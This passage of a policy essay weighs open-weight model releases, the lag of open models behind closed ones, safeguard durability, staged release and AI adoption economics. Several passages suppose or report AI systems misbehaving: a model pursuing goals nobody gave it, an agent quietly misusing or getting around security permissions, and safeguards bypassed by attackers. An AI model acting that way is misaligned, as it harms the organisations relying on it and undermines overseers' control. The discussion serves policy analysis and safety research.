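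On short timelines, the gains for defence and research matter most because they can start on the day of release, while gains from competition may arrive too late. Some of the gains don't require publishing the weights. Mowshowitz passes on a suggestion by Neil Chowdhury that developers give researchers access to a model's internals without putting the weights online. This still carries a risk of leaks, but a smaller one. Closed developers could also exempt vetted defenders from their usual guardrails. Hugging Face's experience suggests that such arrangements were not working well enough in July 2026, so people can't assume that they will replace open weights.

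### Marginal risk and its limits

Defenders of open release usually argue in terms of *marginal risk*, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Kapoor and co-authors developed this into a framework in 2024. An analyst starts with a specific threat, such as phishing emails, and works out how much of the harm would happen anyway and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the harm worse, judges how easily defenders could adapt, and states any uncertainties and assumptions.

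The framework is useful because it requires critics to show that an open model changes outcomes. This is often much harder than showing that the model can write a convincing phishing email, which tells us little if closed models, older open models and ordinary criminals can write one too.

The framework works less well when the model itself may be the danger. It usually compares what an attacker can do with and without the model, which assumes a person who wants to cause harm and might find another tool. If a capable model sometimes pursues goals that nobody gave it, most of the people running copies may be well-meaning, and it is irrelevant what other tools they could have used. The risk then depends on how many copies are running, how much freedom their users give them, and whether anyone can stop them all.

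The breach at Hugging Face shows on a small scale that keeping weights closed does not guarantee safety, because the models belonged to OpenAI, a closed developer. But Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters the company had permanently deactivated the model. If its weights had been public, OpenAI could have switched off only its own copies.

Existing defences also matter less here. Controls on dangerous biological materials may stop a human terrorist, but it is less clear which existing defence would stop thousands of copies of a model that can plan, write software and earn money.

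Each release also changes the baseline for the next one. If ten successive releases each make some attack 10% more likely than the previous release, each looks fairly harmless, but together they make the attack about 2.6 times as likely. An analyst who compares each model only with the best existing open model will miss the total increase. It helps to also compare the risk with the risk at a fixed date, or with a level of harm that society has decided it can't accept.

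### How far behind open models are

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends heavily on how soon someone else will publish an equivalent model. Researchers usually estimate this by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first did as well. The lag is the time between the two releases.

Edwards and Emberson (2026) used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the research organisation Epoch AI's single score for general capability, in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. AISI tested only hacking skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models on its own set of tests.

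| Source | What the testers measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attacks on networks | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2, longer for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
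| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not precise. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scores 151.6 on the general index, with a confidence interval from about 148 to 159. That overlaps with the interval of about 155 to 166 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated an average lag of three months. A change from three to four months could easily be noise.

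AISI's short tests consisted of 70 tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The longer tests included a simulated corporate network with 32 steps between initial access and full success, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, thinks the difference fits a wider pattern in which open models look strong on benchmarks but sometimes generalise less well.

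AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, such as biology, from cyber results.

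The trend in the lag between open and closed models is less clear than the average lag. AISI measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so by its tests the gap had narrowed by July 2026. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI says it can't predict from its results whether open models will make similar jumps. If Epoch counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, its October estimate implies that the model was about as capable as the best closed models of January or February, before the April jumps.

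A lag of only a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another general index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60.

*Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (AISI and CAISI, 2026) found a similar difference for Moonshot's next model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

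Whether open models appear to have caught up in hacking or to be half a year behind also depends on the test. According to Axios, GLM-5.3 beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on a benchmark of finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them on one that involves exploiting vulnerabilities.

### Kapoor's case that proliferation will continue

In June 2026, Kapoor argued that restrictions on US models and chips will probably delay the spread of advanced AI by a few months at most. Some of his five reasons would hold up better than others in a fast transition.

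1. Defences against distillation have not worked. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic refuses customers in China, yet the gap has not grown. This is decent evidence about current defences, although without them the gap might have shrunk further.
2. Chinese developers have made real advances of their own, and cutting them off from US models might push them to innovate more. GLM-5.3 seems to fit this, since Z.ai improved it so much without a new base model, but outsiders can't easily tell how much Z.ai learned from other companies' models.
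3. Once one developer shows that something is possible, others concentrate on it and soon catch up. Kapoor cites reasoning models and coding agents. This works only if the leading developer shows what it has.
4. Many improvements don't need a large training run. Developers can write better software around a model, fine-tune it, or let it use more computing power on each problem. Kapoor infers that new misuse risks would keep emerging for years even if governments banned open models. But the same point counts against publishing a very capable model, because attackers could keep improving their copies.
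5. There is no secret recipe. Developers understand the main training techniques, and they can guess a competitor's plans from its job advertisements. This is probably Kapoor's best reason for the present, and the least certain if AI starts to invent the techniques.

Kapoor concludes that governments should use the few months they can gain to build resilience. Uren (2026) goes further in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, suggesting that the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK and their closest allies no longer believe they can reserve AI's offensive capabilities for well-meaning users.

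Kapoor makes a good case that similar models will keep appearing, and a short lag between them weakens the case against releasing one more model like those already available. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.2, attackers might have had to wait only a month, until Kimi K3 came out. In the worked example about releasing or waiting, that corresponds to a high *q*, which favours release.

Not every release would be nearly harmless, though. If Anthropic published the weights of its best model tomorrow, open models would close the whole gap at once, and defenders would lose the months they would otherwise have had to prepare. Little went wrong after past releases, but that is weak evidence about new ones, because earlier open models couldn't do the things that people now worry about, such as reliably controlling a browser.

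Kapoor acknowledges that many misuse risks depend on AI's absolute capabilities, however small the gap between open and closed models. This is a reason to build defences faster and to judge each release by what the model can do, as well as by how closely it trails the leading models.

### If AI automates AI research inside a few companies

All these estimates come from a period when people still did much of AI research. If AI keeps speeding up that research, as METR found it doing at Anthropic, a four-month lag may come to represent a larger gap in capabilities.

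Suppose open developers are four months behind when the leading companies start to progress twice as fast. If the open developers keep copying each advance four months after it appears, the lag stays at four months, but the gap in capability doubles from four to eight months of progress at the old rate. If they instead continue at their old pace, then after a year the leaders have made 24 months of progress at the old rate and the open developers 12, which widens the gap to 16 months of such progress. The lag, usually measured as the time since the leaders were at the open developers' current level, is then eight months.

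The outcome depends on how much followers can learn from the leaders. A company that automates its research has good reason to use its best model internally first, which would give outsiders less to distil and fewer demonstrations to imitate. Testers would also find the change harder to notice, because they mostly measure how far open models lag behind the closed models that companies have released.

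Several things could help followers catch up. Open developers could automate their own research with models as capable as the ones that sped up Anthropic's work a few months earlier. Employees move between companies, and spies or criminals may steal weights or methods. But followers would still need enough computing power to run many automated researchers, which is a serious obstacle for companies with limited access to advanced chips.

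The capability gap seems more likely to grow than to stay constant, even if the lag in months hardly changes. Nobody has good direct evidence, since full automation hasn't happened. But a policy of permitting releases because followers will catch up anyway depends on the size of that gap, which could change quickly, so whoever adopts the policy should keep measuring it. A wider gap would also make the other side's worry more serious, because a few companies would control abilities that nobody else could match.

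### Safeguards that might survive publication

Much of the problem would disappear if developers could build safeguards that stay in place when other people hold the weights. The most encouraging results come from leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text relevant to biological threats and trained several fairly small models from scratch. Filtering did not hurt the models' performance on unrelated tasks. The filtered models were also more than ten times as resistant to deliberate attempts to teach them the missing material as models given safeguards after the main training run.

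Filtering has clear limits. The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a developer can remove texts about pathogens from the training data but can hardly remove programming from a model that people buy to write software. And because filtering limits a model's knowledge, it offers little protection if the danger comes from the model's goals.

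Other researchers have tried to train models whose safeguards resist tampering. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues re-examined two such methods and found that modest changes to the testing conditions could make the protection fail. They warn that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are. A safeguard that passes its developer's tests may therefore still fail when others test it.

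A developer can also measure how dangerous a model would be if every safeguard failed. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained internal versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger, and they added little to what other open models could already do. OpenAI treated these results as one reason to release the models.

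This is probably the most realistic kind of test available, because the researchers assume competent opponents. But a developer can measure only the capabilities it currently knows how to elicit, and Z.ai's surprise at GLM-5.3's cyber skills shows how quickly that can change. OpenAI's comparison with other open models also has a moving baseline.

Closed models have imperfect safeguards too. The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (Bengio et al., 2025) found that sophisticated attackers could still bypass safeguards about half of the time when they had ten attempts. But developers can monitor and repair the weak safeguards on a closed model, which they cannot do once they release its weights. Safeguards on leading open models have been weak even by the standard of closed models. AISI found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and Kimi K3's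 did not stop the model from attempting to develop exploits.

### Staged and delayed release

In a staged release, a developer gives access to a few trusted users first and widens it if nothing goes wrong. The developer of a closed model can go back a stage at any time, but the developer of an open-weight model can do so only until it releases the weights to the public.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safety controls. During the delay, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with very few conditions. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have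 no control over how people used or modified GLM-5.3 after publication.

Two weeks is better than nothing. The partners could use the model to look for flaws before everyone else had it, and Z.ai's published scores showed outsiders what was coming. But many organisations can't install a security fix in two weeks, let alone replace an old system.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested the model in the interval and published their preliminary assessment on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run, so they based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark. They found that the model was far behind the frontier, but that it completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not prevent offensive use. TechInformed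 reports that Moonshot then released the weights.

That may have been the right decision, given how far behind Kimi K3 was. But no government or company had stated in advance what test result would have stopped the release. A delay has option value only if what people learn could change the decision, and a developer that has already promised a publication date will find it hard to change its mind. A useful staged release would therefore need a threshold set in advance, tests that cover more than one skill, and enough time to run them.

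The US government has concentrated on closed models. In 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary framework under which developers can offer frontier models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026), the framework reportedly does not cover open models so far. If so, officials do not get to see open models before release, even though nobody can suspend them afterwards, whereas officials could ask a company to suspend a closed model. Leaving open models out is defensible while they are clearly less capable than closed ones, but becomes less so as the gap narrows.

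### The open-weights letter and its critics

The dispute became very public in July 2026, when US officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open models. On 22 July, Axios's *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, suspected the companies of seeking rules that would protect them from competitors.

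Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories at the launch, and by 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed. OpenAI and Google joined within days even though both mostly sell closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026), but Anthropic did not sign.

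The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argue that open models let startups, universities and public bodies build on advanced AI without paying frontier prices, keep customers from being locked into one supplier, and let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. They concede that developers lose control of the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they think closed models are risky too, because outsiders can't see how they fail and a few of them could become single points of failure. They ask the government to fund computing power and shared training resources, and to avoid premature restrictions.

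Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and said that stopping US businesses from using Chinese ones would do nothing about criminals or foreign armies. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

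He disagrees with the signatories mainly over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, especially in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while producing a defence would take years. On hacking, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says in The Next Web's article that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, an AI safety group, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week and a hospital cannot. Each may be right about different targets, since a cloud company can update all its machines centrally, while a hospital may have to replace equipment.

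Mowshowitz is much harsher. He thinks the analogy with open-source software mostly fails, and he regards the letter as empty talk from companies that would profit if capable models became cheap, such as Nvidia, which sells chips to everyone who runs them. That commercial interest doesn't make the signatories wrong, and Anthropic has one too. Anton Leicht, whom Mowshowitz quotes, makes a better objection, which is that hardly anyone is trying to ban open models as a category. The issue is how much risk governments will tolerate in a model that anyone can download.

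The signatories don't answer that question. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall. But copies of published weights are already circulating by the time someone demonstrates a serious harm, and those copies could cause it again. The signatories also don't address models that cause harm without a malicious user, although two of them, OpenAI and Hugging Face, had just been on opposite sides of such an incident.

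Most of the benefits the signatories describe don't depend on publishing the most dangerous models. They expect organisations to keep frontier models for frontier problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. Rules that exempt less capable models, as some companies have proposed, would therefore preserve most of what the signatories want. It is still hard to say where the threshold should be, or whether it would bind the developers who matter most. The leading open models are Chinese, and Amodei admits that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective, with the Chinese government's agreement.

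## Promoting adoption across the economy and government

Governments can promote AI adoption by subsidising tools, training people to use them and buying them for their own offices. Adoption looks easier to undo than publishing a model's weights, because an organisation can cancel its subscription, but by then it may have let go of the people who used to do the work. If capabilities rise quickly, organisations may have to reverse course at short notice, so the kind of adoption a government promotes matters a lot.

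### The case for adoption on either timeline

Many benefits of AI begin as soon as people use it. Even if strong AGI arrives in 2028, two years of faster decisions on benefit claims or better medical advice will have been worthwhile. The joint essay in Asterisk gives this as one reason why both camps favour diffusion. It adds that defenders can use AI to respond better to cyberattacks and other threats, and that people learn about AI's weaknesses by using it.

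Some weaknesses in AI systems are hard to find until the systems are used in practice. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict.

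Governments have an extra reason to adopt AI early, because officials who have never worked with AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) will probably struggle to regulate them in a hurry or to tell which claims about them are exaggerated. This experience is useful on long timelines too, but on short ones officials may not have time to get it later.

### How fast adoption is moving

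Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, and to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behavior, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. They also distinguish trying AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but their use took up only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

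The AI Futures Project replies that the argument for slow adoption is based on the most cautious institutions, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may take years to buy a prediction tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that AI spreads easily because it is general and somewhat like a person, so people can fit it into their work as they would a junior colleague.

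These figures are from 2025 or earlier, and each side chose a measure that supports its view. The 76% includes doctors who consulted ChatGPT only once, and measuring work hours doesn't show whether a single answer changed an important decision.

Comparisons with personal computers are just as hard to interpret. Generative AI reached 40% of US adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while PCs reached 20% in three years. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that PCs were expensive and that most people used AI only occasionally, so AI may have spread more slowly when measured by intensity of use. AI Futures expects the time people spend using AI to rise quickly, and in 2025 it cited a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.

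Even heavy use of AI may bring modest results at first. Suppose writing code takes a third of the time needed to produce software. If AI makes that part three times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, programmers finish only about 29% more software.

Both camps expect bottlenecks like this until strong AGI arrives, so slow diffusion today does little to settle the larger dispute. Strong AGI could, by definition, do the other two thirds of the work, and it could also write the new procedures and train the staff. Some obstacles would remain, such as laws that require a human signature, customers who want to deal with a person, and factories that need new machinery. AI Futures accepts that industrial uses face more barriers but doesn't think they are insurmountable.

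AI Futures also argues that averages miss the adopters it considers most important, namely AI companies, politicians and their staff, and the military. METR found that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for most of the company's recent speed-up, which supports this argument for AI companies. They don't need a subsidy to adopt AI. Promoting adoption mostly affects slower organisations, such as hospitals, councils and small firms, so it gives governments little direct influence over whether AI research becomes automated, but much more over how those organisations would cope if it did.

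### What organisations lose the ability to take back

An organisation that hands work to AI usually keeps the ability to do it for a while, then loses it through ordinary staffing decisions. Suppose a benefits office with 100 caseworkers lets AI process its claims and stops hiring. If 15% of the remaining staff leave each year, 61 are left after three years and 44 after five. If the office also uses AI to handle twice as many claims, the 61 could process only about 31% of them by hand at their old speed, and they would probably be slower after three years without practice.

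People may also stop learning the skills before AI takes over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and students expect AI to do a task soon, they have less reason to train for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more necessary. On short timelines, there may not be time for five years of staff turnover, but large layoffs and cancelled training schemes can do similar damage in months.

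A different problem arises when a developer replaces the model inside an AI system and organisations leave the system's permissions unchanged. For example, a company might let an AI agent read its email, change its software and pay small invoices after tests in which the agent was reliable and not very good at getting around security controls. A year later, the developer swaps in a far more capable model. The agent keeps the same name and passwords, but the company's tests are now weak evidence of how reliable it is or whether it could get around those controls.

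AI Futures describes a case where the replacement went wrong immediately. In 2025, the social media site X released an untested update to its built-in chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. X took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. That failure was obvious, but a more capable model that quietly misused its permissions would be harder to notice, and an organisation that had come to depend on it would be reluctant to switch it off.

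A simple remedy is to have permissions expire whenever the model changes, and for the organisation to rerun its tests before renewing them. But this takes staff time with every update, and if capabilities rise quickly, updates will be more frequent and change the model more. Organisations could ask developers to keep the old model available for a few months, but they would then also keep its security flaws.

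### Revenue from adoption

Adoption also pays for developing more capable AI. AI Futures notes that the amount users are willing to pay for AI is growing historically fast, and that in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Developers can also raise money before they earn it, if investors believe the revenue will come. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites the registration statement that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in October, a step towards selling shares to the public. Signs of rising adoption make such shares more attractive.

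Most national adoption programmes would probably increase leading developers' computing power by well under 5%, because companies can also raise money elsewhere and much of the adoption would have happened without help. If developers would triple their computing power every year anyway, a 5% increase would let them reach each level only about 16 days sooner (ln 1.05 ÷ ln 3 of a year). A 30% increase would let them reach it nearly three months sooner.

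The risk of speeding up AI development is a weak argument against helping hospitals use AI, but a somewhat better one against several large governments subsidising frontier models at the same time. On long timelines, faster development may be a benefit. A government worried about this risk can support uses that work with cheaper models, or keep the money from going to frontier developers by spending it on training and testing.

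### Two economic models of adoption

Economists have studied how fast society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, and two of the best-known models lead to opposite advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If so, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will happen. Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, and people learn this equally fast no matter how few sectors have adopted the technology.

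Under these assumptions, a sector should switch once its extra output exceeds

μ × λ × η × (the lasting loss from being stuck after a disaster).

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up as μ falls.

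In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%. If a disaster is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the new technology are then stuck with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. With these numbers, the formula implies that no sector should switch for roughly the first 18 years at the slower rate of improvement, or the first 9 at the faster rate.

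Acemoglu and Lensman find that a better technology should take longer to spread fully, partly because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities. In addition, when most of the benefits lie in the distant future, a short delay loses only a small part of them. They also find that private firms adopt too quickly because the firms bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous sectors until it has proved fairly safe.

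*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models adoption over two periods. People discover harm only by using the technology, so waiting teaches them nothing about it. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals the share of the economy that adopts it in the first.

Suppose adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 4. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. With no chance to learn, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 25%. But if society can adopt fully, find out, and then stop, the expected value is

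1 − 4μ + 0.9(1 − μ),

which is positive as long as μ is below about 39%. The planner accepts a likely loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe in the second.

The table shows the best level of first-period adoption in Gans's model for these illustrative payoffs. In the rows where time reveals harm, laboratory tests are assumed to detect half of all harmful technologies before the second period.

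| How people learn | Can they reverse adoption? | Probability of harm 20% | Probability of harm 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't | Either | 100% | None |
| By using the technology | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| By using the technology | No | 69% | 42% |
| As time passes | Yes | 100% | None |
| As time passes | No | None | None |

Gans points out that the two models give different results because people learn about harm differently in each. If adoption can't be reversed and the probability of harm is 20%, people should start with 69% adoption when they learn about the harm through use, but with none when they learn about it as time passes. Irreversibility is still a reason for caution, since it lowers initial adoption from 100% to 69% in the first case, but it doesn't justify waiting unless people can learn something while they wait.

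Which assumption is right depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory tests work well when conditions in the laboratory resemble those outside, as they often do with medicines. They work less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. For example, students may stop trying because a chatbot can do their homework. Acemoglu and Lensman mention in their conclusion that early adoption might help people learn but might also increase the risks. It seems reasonable to test an AI's hacking ability before release, and to accept that nobody will know how a benefits office copes with AI until one tries it.

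Neither model transfers easily to short timelines. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, two years without a disaster reduce the probability of harm only from 20% to about 18%, so a two-year delay would provide almost no information. Their model also requires the technology to improve more slowly than people discount the future (4% a year in the example), which rules out the explosive growth some people expect from strong AGI. Gans deals mainly with harms like job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and treats fears about AGI as a separate matter.

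Both models also assume a single technology whose danger doesn't change. If developers keep releasing new AI models, two years of safe use may show only that the earlier AI models were safe. What an organisation learns about how it works with AI should stay useful for longer. For example, if an office has learned how quickly its staff can take over from AI, that knowledge will still help when the next AI model arrives, even if the office has to measure the time again.

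Koh and Sanguanmoo's more recent *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) combines the two ways of learning. It studies a regulator who doesn't know how much a company has learned about the risks or how far its interests differ from society's. It shows that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the company can scale up the technology at each date and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. Of the policies with this guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The company can still scale up more slowly than the cap allows if it discovers a problem.

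A ministry could apply this idea to its own work, for example by letting AI decide 5% of routine claims, then 20%, then half, and reviewing the results before each step. Someone would have to measure the scale of adoption and enforce the cap, which is much easier in one ministry than across an economy. Gans's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) makes a modest recommendation, which is to run more small experiments while people can still limit the damage.

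### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose control over their societies through adoption, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power and every use seemed sensible. Neither model includes this risk.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people fairly well. People vote and choose what to buy, but these institutions also need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the US, around 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that reason weakens.

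Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live mainly on oil revenue. These states depend less on taxing their citizens, so their citizens have less influence over them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might develop in the same way. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, so a government that replaced them with AI would lose an informal check on its power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people may be unable to stop this even if they notice it, because competition punishes firms and countries that hold back, and losing influence in one area makes it harder to defend the others. For instance, companies that gain from automation can spend their profits on lobbying. Some remedies also create new dependence. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens don't go hungry, but the state gains leverage over them as their own influence declines.

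Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment leaves out most of politics. He points out that it describes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back, as if societies would drift towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and quarrel over AI, perhaps violently. This may happen before the most advanced systems exist, because people will react to what they think is coming. This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as a forecast, but a weaker reason not to worry, since violent conflict over AI would also be a disaster.

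Others doubt that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that well-aligned AI could handle many problems better and even give people more effective control. It also suggests that people might be able to deal with the problems of gradual disempowerment as they emerge, which may be impossible with an AI takeover or a coup. Its rough guess is that catastrophes from gradual disempowerment are "10X less likely" than ones caused by extreme concentration of power or by misalignment.

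That guess may be about right, but people can respond later only if they still have the means to do so. A LessWrong commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* who is sceptical of complete disempowerment lists three properties of the world that make it less likely, including AI systems that mostly do what their creators intend. The commenter concedes that any of these would be difficult to regain once lost. A trained civil service would also be difficult to regain.

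*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* notes that the whole process of disempowerment might take only a handful of years. Opposition of the kind Jedlička expects needs time to organise, elect governments and change laws. Short timelines would leave less time for this, but also less time for institutions to become dependent on AI.

The argument matters most for government adoption. Citizens may lose a good deal of influence if a government automates the police, the army or the courts, even if the AI works perfectly and obeys every lawful order, whereas they lose hardly any if it automates letters about parking permits. Ordinary tests of accuracy and cost wouldn't detect this loss, so a government that relies on them alone will tend to automate too much of its security services.

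### Sorting adoption by how easily people can reverse it

These risks differ so much between uses that a general policy of promoting or delaying adoption makes little sense. A more useful question for each use is who would do the work if the AI system had to stop tomorrow.

| Kind of adoption | Example | What reversal takes | Policy on short timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance | A doctor writes a treatment plan and asks AI to look for mistakes | The doctor stops asking | Promote it now |
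| Automation with a tested fallback | AI decides routine benefit claims, and caseworkers regularly practise taking over | Hours or weeks of slower service | Promote it, on condition that the office pays for the fallback |
| Autonomous control of critical systems | AI runs an electricity grid, and nobody could take over in time | New staff and perhaps new systems, which could take years | Don't do it |

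Using AI to assist staff is probably a low-regret policy. It brings benefits within days, teaches people what AI gets wrong, and leaves them able to do the job themselves. If transformative AI takes longer to arrive, the organisation can automate more later and will have lost only some savings. Both camps agree that current AI should not control critical systems autonomously. The AI 2027 team add in the Asterisk essay that it might one day make sense to give AI important responsibilities, after developers have rigorously shown that the systems are aligned or under adequate control.

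These kinds of adoption can turn into one another without anyone deciding it. A busy doctor may start letting AI write the plan and only glance at it, though officially the AI is still assisting. After a few years, a younger colleague may never have learned to write one. Much adoption also happens without the employer's knowledge, as with the doctors who consult chatbots on their own initiative, so a hospital that wanted to stop using a particular model might be unable to find out who was using it.

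Organisations should therefore test a fallback, not just describe it in a contingency plan. The benefits office could switch off its AI for one day every three months and count how many claims the caseworkers complete. If they complete half the normal number in the first year and a third in the second, the office knows that it is losing the ability to go back to working without the AI, and roughly how fast. It might decide that a third is enough, provided the most urgent claims come first. It could also repeat the test whenever the developer replaces the model, and renew the system's permissions only afterwards.

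Keeping a working fallback costs money, and competition discourages firms from spending it. Suppose AI cuts a company's costs by 40% and a fallback uses up a quarter of that saving. The company still saves 30%, but a competitor without a fallback saves the full 40% and can charge less. The competitor will look better run until it has to switch its AI system off. Governments can't easily stop firms from skipping fallbacks across the whole economy, but they can make a tested fallback a condition of their own contracts and subsidies, starting with the next ones they sign.

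## Cyber, biological and social defences

Defences against hacking, disease and sudden job loss rarely harm anyone. A country with more secure hospital computers and a full stockpile of masks is better off even if AI develops slowly, and the loss from a late defence is limited. On short timelines, the main doubt is whether these defences will be ready, since a vaccine factory that opens in 2031 won't help anyone in 2028.

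### The adaptation buffer

When a leading developer builds a model with a dangerous ability, most attackers have to wait until cheaper or openly available models have it too. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Georgetown University policy researcher Helen Toner calls this wait an *adaptation buffer* because defenders can already see what attackers will soon be able to do. The buffer ends because any fixed level of ability quickly becomes cheaper to reproduce. Toner notes that a task which needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

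A defence is ready in time if

F + M + I < B,

where F is the time defenders need to find the weakness, M the time to make a remedy, I the time to install it where it matters, and B the length of the buffer.

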